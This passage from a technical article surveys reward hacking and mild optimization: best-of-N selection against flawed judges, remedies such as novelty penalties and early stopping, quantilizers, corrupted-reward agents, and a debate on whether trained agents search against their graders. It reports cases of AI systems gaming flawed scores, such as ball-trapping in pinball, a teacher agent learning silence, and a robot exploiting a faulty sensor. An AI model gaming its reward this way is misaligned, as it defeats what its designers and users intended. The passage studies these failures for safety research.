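The paper also presents a theorem that average true value has at most one turning point as N grows, for any bounded, non-negative true value. This holds if r(u) changes direction at most once, but not in general. For example, suppose answers are right if they fall between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the judge's scores or above the 99.9th, and wrong otherwise. Accuracy is 40% with one sample, 61% with three, 5% with 50 and 63% with 1,000, so it turns twice. A developer who sees accuracy peak and fall therefore can't be sure that it won't recover with more samples.

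The researchers tested their method on judges trained from a larger reward model's preferences, as in the experiment by Gao and colleagues. They used 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, and in some runs 25% of the judge's training labels were noisy. When true value rose and then fell, they could find a setting that kept it at its peak. When a judge's scores always conflicted with the true scores, the best setting was not to select.

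### Penalties for unfamiliar answers

If judges fail mainly on unusual answers, a program can lower the scores of those answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tried this with a method they call caution. They trained a small network to predict the judge's internal activations, the numbers that it computes while it reads an answer. They used ordinary answers from the generator as training data, so the network predicts well for familiar answers and badly for unfamiliar ones. The program then ranks answers by

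new score = judge's score − λ × prediction error

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This reverses a technique from reinforcement learning that rewards a program for exploring situations in which its predictions fail.

They tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter generator and a general-purpose reward model. The table shows the highest accuracy reached at any number of samples, then the accuracy at 512 samples. GSM8K is Cobbe and colleagues' set of school math problems, MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BIG-Bench Hard contains difficult reasoning tasks of other kinds.

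| Ranking | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Judge with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and also raised the peak. On the two harder sets, the program did best when it ignored the judge and picked the most familiar answer, even though the penalty network had seen only GSM8K answers in training. Picking the most familiar answer resembles Eikema and Aziz's rule for translation, which picks the output most similar to the others. The results on the harder sets are good evidence for the penalty, but they also mean that this judge was poor at those tasks, so the penalty might help much less with a judge trained for them.

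On a question about laundry, the judge ranked a wrong answer first out of 1,000. The answer was long, went through numbered steps and ignored the instruction on how to write the final number. The penalty moved it down to 996th. On another question, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the requested format from 976th to first. Part of the benefit may therefore come from favoring the expected format, and a penalty of this kind could also lower the rank of a correct answer that uses an unusual method.

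Larger penalty networks predicted the judge's activations with about half the error of small ones, but accuracy with 512 samples was lower, at 78% to 80% instead of 81% to 82%. Yu and colleagues think the larger networks also predicted well for unfamiliar answers, and so penalized those answers less.

Novelty scores barely worked for Tian and colleagues' planner, perhaps because the planner could keep adjusting its plans until their predicted endings looked ordinary. Best-of-N can't adjust an answer to make it look more familiar, so it can lower the novelty penalty only by drawing an answer that already looks familiar.

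### Softer selection and early stopping

The softer selection that Khattar and colleagues tried on the robot arm also works for a language model's answers. The parameter λ sets how strongly the program favors high scores. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, the best λ is where score and true value stop being correlated among the answers the program would choose. At a lower λ, higher-scoring answers still tend to be better, so raising λ helps.

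One test used a judge that was correct except for the top 5% of scores, where it ranked answers in reverse. With about 50 samples or more, soft selection with the best λ gave about 10% more true value than ordinary best-of-N. A low λ protects against overrated answers but also discards some of the information in a good judge's scores.

Yano and colleagues instead stop sampling early, using a method that doesn't require true scores. After drawing at least 32 answers to a question, their program fits two normal curves to the judge's scores and treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of the right answers. If the other curve has the larger spread, the program estimates n* and stops once it has drawn that many answers.

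The table compares the usual method with early stopping, using up to 8,192 samples. The last three columns cover only the problems on which reward hacking occurred.

| Judge | All problems, no stopping | All problems, early stopping | Computation saved | Hacked problems, 32 samples | Hacked problems, 8,192 samples | Hacked problems, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen 1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 28% | 15.8% | 3.7% | 7.9% |
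| Skywork-Qwen 4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 21% | 25.2% | 17.9% | 20.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 28% | 15.7% | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| Llama 8B RM-RB2 | 34.3% | 35.0% | 32% | 19.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% |

Early stopping saved between a fifth and a third of the computation and barely reduced overall accuracy. On the hacked problems it prevented only part of the decline, and a fixed limit of 32 samples would have done better. The figures for 8,192 samples depend heavily on single answers, because each problem had only 10,000 stored answers and more than half of draws that large include the one the judge scored highest.

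The method fails if wrong answers score higher on average than correct ones, because it then swaps the labels of the two groups. It could also stop just before accuracy recovered, but the conditions for that held in only 1.4% of cases.

Nobody has compared all of these remedies on the same problems and judges. Early stopping is the easiest to add and the only one that saves computation, but it can't raise accuracy above its peak. Soft selection needs some true scores for calibration and still requires generating every answer. The penalty needs an extra network, but it changes which answers rank highest, so it can improve results even with few samples. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that the choice of metric also matters. They evaluate methods by win rate, which compares pairs of answers, because reward models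 learn from such comparisons. Best-of-N is still open to reward hacking under this metric, but they propose a variant that provably eliminates it.

### When more samples keep helping

Accuracy can keep rising even when the judge is imperfect. In the theory of Yano and colleagues, it approaches 100% whenever right answers dominate the very highest scores. With normally distributed scores, this happens if right answers have the larger spread, or if the spreads are equal and right answers have the higher mean. Heavy-tailed scores aren't harmful either if the right answers have the heavier tail.

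An imperfect judge makes the failure rate fall more slowly as the number of answers, N, grows. With an exact checker, which accepts every right answer and no wrong ones, the program fails only if all N answers are wrong. If each answer has probability p of being right, the chance of that is (1 − p)^N, so doubling N squares the failure rate. If 1% of the generator's answers are right, the program fails 37% of the time with 100 samples, 13% with 200 and 2% with 400. With an imperfect judge and normally distributed scores, the failure rate falls roughly as a power of N even in the favorable case, so each doubling divides it by a roughly constant factor, which may be only slightly more than 1.

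Even a nearly exact checker limits how accurate the system can become. Khattar and colleagues cite work that used unit tests to choose among computer programs. Unit tests run a program on sample inputs and compare its output with the expected output. In that work, wrong programs that passed the tests limited the benefit of more samples. Suppose the tests pass every right program and one wrong program in 1,000, and the system picks at random among those that pass. If one program in 100 is right, accuracy levels off at 91%. On a harder task where only one in 10,000 is right, accuracy levels off at 9% with the same tests, because about ten wrong programs pass for every right one. Extra samples don't lower accuracy, since all passing programs get the same score and a longer search can't find a wrong one that ranks above the rest.

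## Quantilizers: a proposal to limit how far the search can go

Early stopping, soft selection and penalties for unfamiliar answers depend on some knowledge or guess about where a judge goes wrong. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a method whose guarantee holds wherever the errors are. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution that people trust, then picks one at random from a top fraction, such as the top 10% or the top 1%. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, suggests using the actions a person might take as the base distribution, so that the program behaves like a cross between a person and a maximizer.

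The wider research aim, called mild optimization or limited optimization, is to build systems that pursue a goal without maximizing its score.

### The rule and its guarantee

A quantilizer with top fraction q works like this:

1. Draw N actions from the base distribution.
2. Compute a predicted score for each.
3. Keep the top fraction q of them.
4. Choose one of these at random and carry it out.

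As N grows, this approaches an exact quantilizer, which ranks the whole base distribution. When q is 1, the program imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks toward zero, it becomes a maximizer, but only over actions the base distribution can produce.

To derive the guarantee, let γ(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution. The top fraction has a total probability of q, so choosing from it at random gives each action in it a probability of γ(a)/q and every other action a probability of zero. (An action that straddles the cutoff gets only part of this.) No action is therefore more than 1/q times as likely as it was. For an event E, such as "the action floods the workshop", adding up the actions in E gives

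probability of E under the quantilizer ≤ γ(E) / q

If h(a) is the harm an action does, and is never negative, weighting each action by its harm gives

expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution

The proof doesn't use the predicted scores, so the limit holds even if the program gives its highest scores to exactly the worst actions. The designers also don't need to know what the harm is.

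MIRI adds that quantilizers are optimal among rules with this guarantee. A rule that gave some action a probability above γ(a)/q would break the limit if that action were the only harmful one. A quantilizer gets the highest average score possible under that cap because it gives actions as much probability as the cap permits, starting with the highest-scoring, until the probabilities add up to 1.

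Suppose one person in 10,000 would flood the workshop while filling the cauldron. A 0.1-quantilizer based on what people do would flood it at most one time in 1,000. Mickey loses 10 points per flood, so the expected damage rises from 0.001 to at most 0.01. If people fill the cauldron 95% of the time and the best tenth of their plans succeed 99.9% of the time, quantilizing gains 0.049, which is worth the extra risk. If people already succeed 99.9% of the time, quantilizing adds risk for almost no gain, and Mickey should just imitate them.

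The guarantee offers no protection if the base distribution is untrustworthy. In the earlier example of random plans, one plan in ten is to pour without stopping, so a 0.1-quantilizer could flood the workshop every time.

### The matching limit for best-of-N

Best-of-N has a similar limit, and the same argument proves both. Suppose a program draws N actions from the base distribution and picks at random among the k with the highest scores. If a kind of action has probability p under the base distribution, the N draws contain Np actions of that kind on average, so the top k contain at most Np on average. The program picks each of the top k with probability 1/k, so the probability that it picks an action of that kind is at most Np/k. This limit is Np for best-of-N, where k = 1, and p/q for a quantilizer, where k = qN.

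Sriraman and Block analyze this rule for language models. They set k to N/M, rounded up, so no answer becomes more than M times as likely as before.

The table shows what the limits allow for an event with a base probability of one in a million, such as a disastrous action that always gets the highest score. The last two columns assume 10,000 independent decisions.

| Method | Chance in one decision | Average number of times in 10,000 decisions | Chance of at least once |
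|---|---|---|---|
| One draw, no selection | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Best of 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| Best of 1,000,000 | 63% | 6,321 | nearly 100% |

With a million draws, Np is 1, so the limit gives no protection, and the table shows the exact chance instead.

Best-of-100 and a 0.01-quantilizer have the same limit on worst-case risk, but the quantilizer gets slightly better scores on average. It always picks from the top 1% of the base distribution, while best-of-100 picks from below that range 37% of the time. The average percentile of the choice is 99.5 for the quantilizer and 99.0 for best-of-100.

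Best-of-N and quantilizers also respond differently to more computing power. More draws loosen the limit on best-of-N, but they only help a quantilizer with a fixed q estimate more accurately where the top fraction begins. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-N suffers from reward hacking when N is large, and presents an algorithm for language models with a property comparable to the quantilizer's. The algorithm generates answers and rejects some of them by a rule that allows for errors in the judge's scores, and its performance provably doesn't degrade as N grows.

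### Why directed search has no such limit

Suppose a plan for the broom consists of 40 yes-or-no choices, each on whether to pour another bucket at a certain moment. Under the base distribution, each choice is a fair coin toss, so the plan to pour all 40 buckets has a probability of 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in 1.1 trillion. The probability that best-of-41 outputs this plan is at most about one in 27 billion.

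Now suppose that every extra bucket raises the predicted score slightly. A hill climber starts with a random plan, tries changing each choice once, and keeps each change that raises the score. After 41 evaluations, including the first plan, it is certain to have the 40-bucket plan, making that plan 1.1 trillion times as likely as it was under the starting distribution. That is far fewer evaluations than the million that made best-of-N dangerous in the table.

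The number of evaluations limits how far independent sampling can move away from familiar actions, but it doesn't limit directed search in the same way. Even with very little computing time, a directed search can find an action that its starting distribution would almost never produce.

The same thing happens when a search selects in rounds. CEM, for example, fits each new round of 300 candidates to the best 30 of the last. Even if each round only quantilized the previous round's distribution with q = 0.1, it could make an action up to 10 times as likely, so after six rounds and 1,800 candidates the action could be up to a million times as likely as it was at the start. CEM actually has no such limit, because fitting a new distribution can put probability in places where the old one had almost none.

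Very selective quantilizers need a lot of computation. To find the top fraction q of actions by sampling, a program needs at least about 1/q draws, or a billion draws if q is one in a billion. Directed search would find high-scoring actions much faster, but it would lose the quantilizer's guarantee unless the program also ensured that it chose them with the right probabilities.

### Agents with corrupted rewards

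*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that receive a wrong reward in some situations. In one example, water from a shower damages a household robot's reward sensor, which then gives the highest possible reading whenever the robot is in the shower. The paper first proves that no agent can handle this problem without some assumption about the errors. The robot has no way to tell whether the shower reading or the reward for baking cakes is the corrupt one.

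They then assume that only a small fraction f of states is corrupt and that good states are common. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and for any threshold δ, at least a fraction 1 − δ of states have a true reward of δ or more. They also assume that the agent can reach any state and stay there. The agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, and settles in one of them at random.

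In the worst case, only a share 1 − δ of the states qualifies, all the corrupt states are among them, and those have a true reward of zero. The average true reward is then at least

δ × (1 − f / (1 − δ))

This lower bound is highest when 1 − δ = √f, where it equals (1 − √f)². If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the agent chooses among the top 3.2% and gets at least 0.94, so it loses at most about 0.06. If 1% are corrupt, it gets at least 0.81, and if 10% are corrupt, at least 0.47. Under the same conditions, both an agent that maximizes the observed reward and a Bayesian agent that tries to allow for the corruption can lose nearly everything.

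The result depends on choosing among states rather than actions. Suppose 99 of 100 buttons lead to the shower and the other leads to a good state with a slightly lower observed reward. A quantilizer that ranks buttons ends up in the shower, because nearly all the high-scoring buttons lead there. One that chooses between the two states picks the good one half the time. A base distribution can therefore look varied while most of its options depend on the same error. Everitt and colleagues also give a version for agents that can't stay in one state, which requires the candidate policies to earn their rewards in different places. Its guarantee can be much weaker, and they present it as a theoretical construction too slow to run.

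In their experiment, an agent moved around a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9, and the empty tiles were worth 0.1. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. Q-learning is a standard method that learns which actions lead to the most reward and usually takes the best one.

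| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | Random pick among the high tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

The last column comes from a simple calculation. For instance, with four goal tiles, the agent should pick one of them four times in five and earn 0.9. The results match the calculation well for two and four goal tiles. With one goal tile, two of the three quantilizers did far worse, although all three thresholds admit the same two tiles. Randomness means the agent is no longer almost certain to fail, but individual runs still varied a lot because an agent that settles on the corrupt tile earns almost nothing.

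Everitt and colleagues speculate about how a quantilizer would handle a boat-racing game that another program played by circling in a lagoon to hit the same targets repeatedly. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning the race, so a quantilizer could accept the lower score and choose from many ways of winning. In other cases, such as when an agent can take control of its own reward signal, a quantilizer would probably have to give up much more reward.

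### Imitating the best demonstrations

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers that learned from recordings of people. Each quantilizer was a network trained to imitate only the top fraction of the recordings, ranked by a faulty score. The paper compared this with imitating all the recordings and with maximizing the score by reinforcement learning.

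| Task | Faulty score | True value | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | How far a one-legged robot leans forward | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell |
| Video Pinball | Points in the game | Points, minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

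The quantilizers beat the maximizer on all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only on Hopper, with q = 0.01. On the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than imitation, likely in part because there was too little data. There were 3,835 recordings for Hopper but only 380 for Video Pinball, and the top 1% of 380 is about four games.

The successes also didn't follow the theory. Carey divides true value into the score and a hidden part that the score omits. If the hidden part is never positive and costs the demonstrators k points on average, then

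average true value of the quantilizer ≥ its average score − k/q

Of the three tasks, only Video Pinball meets the condition, because a player there can lose hidden points but not gain any. Yet the quantilizers did best on Hopper, where the guarantee did not apply.

The condition matters because large benefits can offset large harms. Suppose half of all ordinary actions have a hidden effect of +1,000 and the other half −1,000, perhaps through long chains of unforeseeable consequences. People break even on average, but a 0.5-quantilizer could choose only from the bad half and lose 1,000 every time. This stays within the 1/q limit because average harm has only doubled, from 500 to 1,000, but the benefits that offset it are gone. Carey shows that if the hidden part can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

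More recent experiments with methods related to quantilizers fit Carey's results. When Khattar and colleagues had a robot arm choose less strictly among 75 candidates, its rate of safe completion rose by one to four percentage points. When Bakshi and Bose's planner used a learned scorer, gentle search beat hard search in all five comparisons but beat the imitating policy in only one. Searching less hard reliably works better than maximizing a bad score, but whether it works better than ignoring the score depends on how good the score is.

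### When the base distribution is a learned imitation

Demski and Garrabrant ask where trusted distributions would come from. Spreading probability evenly over everything the program could do is simple but not safe. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers with a uniform base distribution among the decision rules that tend to seek power. Roughly, this is because a position with more options leads to more of the possible outcomes, so for most scoring functions it also leads to more of the top-scoring fraction.

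The usual proposal is to sample actions from a model that has learned to imitate people. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online forum post, suggests building a quantilizer by conditioning such a model, for example by asking it for the kind of plan that would score in the top 1%. But the 1/q limit then applies to the model's probabilities rather than to people's. If people would never do something and the model gives it a probability of one in 1,000, a 0.001-quantilizer could do it every time.

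Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that even an ideal imitator makes this kind of error. They study an agent that maximizes reward while keeping its total Kullback–Leibler divergence from the imitator under a limit, which they describe as closely related to quantilization. Their imitator is a Bayesian reasoner that considers every computable hypothesis about how people act and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The argument runs as follows:

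1. Take any hypothesis that fits people's behavior so far, and any event that has never happened.
2. Add a clause to the hypothesis: after this event, do whatever maximizes the agent's reward.
3. The new hypothesis fits the data exactly as well as the old one, because the event hasn't happened yet.
4. If the clause adds Δ bits to the program, the new hypothesis has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the old one, and no amount of earlier data changes that ratio.

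When the event happens, the imitator therefore assigns reward-maximizing behavior a probability of at least about 2^−Δ, even if people would never behave that way. Switching to this behavior adds about Δ bits of divergence. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly. They compare it to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous amounts of data.

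This problem is more serious for a quantilizer with a smaller q. If the clause takes 20 bits and the imitator gives the behavior a probability of one in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer would choose it at most once in 10,000 decisions. The problem therefore mainly affects quantilizers that are very selective or make many decisions.

To see whether real models have this weakness, the researchers had an agent play a teacher in a written conversation. The student was Mixtral, an openly available language model, and the agent also had to stay close to Mixtral in its own writing. Its reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded, and an empty reply counted as neutral. The agent had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. (A nat is a unit of divergence, and making an event with probability p certain costs ln(1/p) nats. A budget of 10 is therefore enough to make an event with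 a probability of about one in 22,000 certain.)

With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. Most of the divergence came at the start, because once both had been silent for a while, ordinary Mixtral also predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the agent moved toward silence but only partly succeeded. Another language model compared transcripts and rated ordinary Mixtral better than the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as frequent, so a smaller divergence per word did not prevent it.

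Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they're right, the agent was close to the model but far from the people the model imitates. The experiment doesn't test the whole theory, since the agent was too weak to look for complicated ways of maximizing reward. It also tests a divergence budget, which can be looser than a quantilizer's limit. In the earlier Pareto example, a divergence of only 0.15 was enough to multiply the probability of scores over 1,000 by ten million, while a 0.01-quantilizer can multiply it by at most 100.

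The proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator. For each action, it uses the lowest probability assigned by any still-plausible hypothesis about what the person would do. Suppose three plausible hypotheses give one action 70%, 80% and 90%, and the alternative 30%, 20% and 10%. The imitator gives the first action 70% and the second 10%, and asks the person for help the remaining 20% of the time. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would, so a limit set relative to the imitator also holds relative to the person.

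Under the theory's assumptions, requests for help become rare over time. But one of those assumptions, which Demski questioned, is that the true hypothesis is among those the imitator starts with. Cohen and colleagues also couldn't test such an imitator, because nobody has found a practical way to build one.

### The cost of restraint

The 1/q limit applies to excellent actions as well as terrible ones. If one plan in a million would cure a disease, a 0.01-quantilizer finds it at most once in 10,000 tries. It would find the plan reliably only if q were around one in a million, and then a disaster with the same base probability could be just as likely. A quantilizer can do somewhat better than the people it draws on, but it can't regularly produce something almost none of them would have thought of.

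*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, rejects quantilizers because restricting all of an agent's planning would probably make it perform significantly worse, and the safety benefit probably would not justify that loss. It presents limiting the type of optimization as a more promising approach. For example, developers can avoid rewarding an agent for writing tests and code together, so that it gains nothing by writing tests that its own code will easily pass.

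The penalty for unfamiliar answers that Yu and colleagues tried also avoids a uniform restriction. It takes advantage of the fact that a real judge's errors usually aren't the worst possible. A quantilizer restricts its search to guard against the worst possible errors, even when the actual ones are mild. But its guarantee doesn't depend on recognizing unfamiliar answers, which novelty scores have failed to do before.

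Designers will also be tempted to make q smaller. Demski and Garrabrant compare q to a knob that seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly all at once. If a one-in-a-million disaster always scores highest, a developer who runs 1,000 tests at q = 0.01 has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. The scores will look better as q gets smaller, but at q = 0.000001 the disaster happens every time.

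### Many decisions

If total harm is the sum of the harms from separate decisions, its expected value is still at most 1/q times what it would be under the base distribution. That limit is predictable, but it can still be too high, as with the 63% chance over 10,000 decisions.

Harm that comes from a combination of decisions can grow much faster. Suppose a program makes 20 yes-or-no choices, and the base distribution tosses a coin for each. Any particular sequence then has a probability of about one in a million. A program that quantilizes each choice separately with q = 0.5 can take the higher-scoring option every time and so produce one particular sequence with certainty. That sequence becomes about a million times as likely, although no single choice becomes more than twice as likely.

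The remedy is to quantilize the whole policy at once, so that with q = 0.5 no complete sequence can become more than twice as likely. Although the number of policies is huge, *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an algorithm whose running time grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem. It applies to problems with a finite number of states and known probabilities, and makes quantilizing roughly as hard as ordinary optimization. The drawback is that the whole series of decisions shares a single factor of 1/q. In the example with 20 choices, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 could do no better than pick at random from the top half of random sequences.

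### When the chosen action is another search

A program that accepts any good enough plan might build a maximizer, since that is an effective way to get a good enough result. MIRI argues that building a maximizer isn't necessarily an effective way to quantilize. If handing the task to a maximizer is very unlikely under the base distribution, a quantilizer will rarely do it, even if doing so would earn a very high score.

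A quantilizer can still start a stronger search if plans to do so are common enough in its base distribution. People who face a hard planning problem often run an optimization program. If one in 100 of the plans in the base distribution is to write a program that searches for the highest score, and those plans get the highest predicted scores, a 0.01-quantilizer will choose one every time. That program's search is not limited by what people usually do. Demski and Garrabrant also point out that a quantilizer that improves itself or builds other agents has no special reason to make its successor a quantilizer. Designers could remove plans that start a stronger search from the base distribution, but they would have to recognize every such plan, including asking someone else to run the search.

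## Whether trained agents search this way

Soares's scheme clearly describes programs built to search, such as a planner that scores 9,000 action sequences or a system that returns the best of 100 answers. It is less clear whether the scheme also describes trained agents. Developers adjust a large neural network until it behaves well, but they don't write a step that compares actions, so nobody knows in advance whether the network contains one.

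In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that a capable agent doesn't have to look for the plans its own evaluator rates highest, and that designers risk problems if they build one that does. In a long online discussion that followed, other researchers accepted part of the argument and disputed the rest.

### Turner's argument

Turner criticized a common design with two parts, an actor that proposes plans and a grader that scores them. Suppose the grader estimates how many diamonds a plan would produce. If the actor's only aim is a high grade, it isn't trying to make diamonds. A plan that the grader overrates serves that aim just as well as one that makes many diamonds, and often better. The grader can be a formula in the agent's own program, like the predicted score in Soares's scheme, so the actor doesn't need to tamper with any physical device.

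Turner illustrated this with two versions of a boy whose mother wants him to work hard at school. The first wants her to judge that he is working hard, and he plans with a mental model of her judgments. The second just wants to work hard. They behave alike at first. Then the first boy notices that his model predicts a better judgment from her when he is near the gym teacher, whom she has a crush on, so he works a little less and spends more time near the gym. As he gets cleverer, he finds stranger flaws in the model, while the second boy has no reason to look for them.

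The second boy still predicts and compares. Turner objects to making a high score the purpose of planning, and someone who thinks of five ways to spend a day with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun isn't doing that. Turner also reported rarely considering more than three plans at a time, and the optimizer's curse is much weaker with three options than with a million.

Turner made a similar case against a plain argmax over all possible plans. Designers would have to score every plan correctly, including the most misleading ones, so they would spend effort protecting the score from a search that they were also spending resources to run. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader able to withstand an actor of comparable intelligence, even for a goal as simple as planting flowers.

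A participant in the discussion added a reason why an agent might avoid such a search of its own accord. Suppose the agent uses its evaluator to rate the plan "search all plans and carry out the one with the highest score". If the agent knows that its evaluator makes mistakes, it can predict that the search will probably pick a plan the evaluator has overrated. It then gives the search a low rating and considers a few promising plans instead.

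This only works if the agent has a rough estimate of how unreliable its scores are. The planners that Tian and colleagues studied had no such estimate. Their predicted costs kept falling while their plans got worse, so nothing in the search indicated that it should stop.

### Whether some stage must still compare plans

Several critics thought that people also choose roughly by comparing plans by score, and doubted that a very capable agent could do without it. They also pointed out that considering only three plans isn't safe in itself, because some process has to produce those three. If an agent's habits reliably suggest plans from the best millionth of all possible plans, they already select as strongly as a very wide search. Any mistake in the process that formed the habits could affect all three plans.

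Another criticism was that training can instill the wrong values. A trainer who means to reward an agent for producing diamonds, but sometimes mistakes pictures of diamonds for real ones, may end up with an agent that wants the pictures. Turner replied that an agent's values don't have to be perfect, because the agent isn't searching for flaws in them.

One critic replied with the example of an agent that really wants diamonds and runs a fleet of factories to make them. The agent looks for a cheaper method and finds one that leaves some impurities in the stones, so it has to judge whether an impure stone is still a diamond. If its concept of a diamond is too loose to settle this correctly, its search for savings will tend to lead it to make stones that it wrongly counts as diamonds, even though it never wanted to fool itself.

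The factory example is convincing because the optimizer's curse doesn't depend on motive. Smith and Winkler's decision maker wants the best option and still tends to choose one with an inflated estimate. Motive matters once the agent learns of the error, because an agent that wants diamonds will then drop the plan, while one that wants a high score will keep it. Turner's distinction therefore offers some protection against errors the agent can recognize. For other errors, the danger depends on how many plans the agent considers and how it finds them.

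Critics also expected that if one developer built an agent that doesn't maximize, another developer's maximizer would outcompete it. Turner expected the reverse, because a full search wastes computing power on plans that only look good. The experiments on planners support each side under different conditions. More searching hurt Tian and colleagues' planner on the Wall task, where its model was faulty, but greatly helped Bakshi and Bose's two-legged runner when the simulator and the scorer were both correct. A maximizer has an advantage if its scores are accurate enough for the amount of searching it does.

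The participants also disagreed about where an agent's abilities come from. A language model learns a great deal by imitating human text, without having to choose anything by its predicted results. One participant expected imitation to match the best people but not far exceed them, and concluded that a much more capable system would have to select actions by their consequences. Even if that is true, the selection could happen during training, and the finished agent might not search when it acts.

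### Rewriting a random draw as maximization

An agent could also draw its action from a learned distribution, tilted toward actions with good predicted results. A reply in the discussion was that this is still maximization, with a cost for unusual actions. Let M(a) be the probability of action a in the learned distribution and u(a) its predicted score. Suppose the agent chooses a new distribution π to make

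Σ π(a) × u(a) − T × Σ π(a) × ln(π(a) / M(a))

as large as possible. The first sum is the average predicted score. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the learned distribution, and T sets the price of each unit of it. The best choice is

π*(a) = M(a) × exp(u(a) / T) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, rewrite the whole expression as T × ln Z minus T times the divergence of π from π*. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is never negative, so the expression is largest when π equals π*.

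The algebra is correct, but the agent maximizes over distributions, not single actions. Another participant illustrated the difference with a language model that has to write a long essay in praise of a company. Drawing five essays and returning the most positive one will probably give a readable result, but searching every possible text for the best combination of positive tone and log probability may well return the word "good" repeated hundreds of times. The empty translation scored highest in much the same way. So an argument against searching for the single best action doesn't automatically apply to an agent that draws from π*.

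### How much softmax helps

If the learned distribution gives every plan the same probability, the formula becomes softmax, which selects each plan with probability proportional to exp(score / T), where T is the temperature. Khattar and colleagues tried this kind of softer selection on the robot arm. One participant argued that practical agents will use something like softmax, because predictions about the distant future are so uncertain that a strict argmax mostly selects errors. A critic replied that softmax and argmax give the same result when one score is far above the others.

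Suppose a million ordinary plans each score 1, and one mistaken plan is really worth 0 but has a score of s. Softmax chooses the mistaken plan with probability

exp((s − 1) / T) / (1,000,000 + exp((s − 1) / T))

| Rule | Mistaken plan scores 10 | Mistaken plan scores 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, temperature 2 | 0.009% | 1.3% |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | 0.8% | 99.4% |
| Softmax, temperature 0.5 | 98.5% | nearly 100% |
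| Plain argmax | 100% | 100% |

At temperature 1, the critic is right about a score of 20 but wrong about a score of 10. The mistaken plan becomes more likely than all the others combined once its lead exceeds ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8 points, which is also the divergence penalty for making a one-in-a-million plan certain. A score of 20 gives the plan a lead of 19 points, while a score of 10 gives it a lead of only 9.

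Softmax's protection therefore depends on the size of the errors relative to the temperature. If mistaken plans that score 10 remain one in a million, the risk stays at 0.8% when the search examines ten million plans instead of one million. But a wider search can also find a rarer plan with a larger error, and eventually will if the errors are heavy-tailed. Unlike softmax's protection, a quantilizer's limit holds however high the mistaken plan scores.

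Raising the temperature also makes excellent plans less likely to be chosen. Softmax probabilities depend only on the scores, so an excellent plan that deserves its score of 10 has just a 0.8% chance too.

### Search by the agent and selection by training

In Bird and Layzell's experiment, only the genetic algorithm searched. It kept a circuit that amplified a radio signal, but the circuit itself didn't compare options. Reinforcement learning can select a neural network's behavior in the same way, by making whatever earned a high reward more common. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that developers have to design training tasks carefully, or models will settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. A model may then keep using such a solution without comparing it with alternatives.

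| | Selection by training | Search by the agent when it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Behavior the network tried during training | Plans the agent considers now |
| Score | The reward that the training process measured | The agent's own prediction |
| Errors it can exploit | Mistakes in the reward, in situations that came up in training | Mistakes in the agent's predictions or scoring, including in new situations |
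| Remedy | Correct the reward and retrain | Correct the agent's predictions or scoring |

Training can't reinforce a cheat that the network never tries. A very rare cheat may never come up in a short training run, though it probably will in a long enough one. Once it has earned a reward, training makes it more common, which gives it more chances to be rewarded again. But an agent that searches when it acts can find a plan that neither it nor anyone else has tried, because it only needs to predict the plan's outcome.

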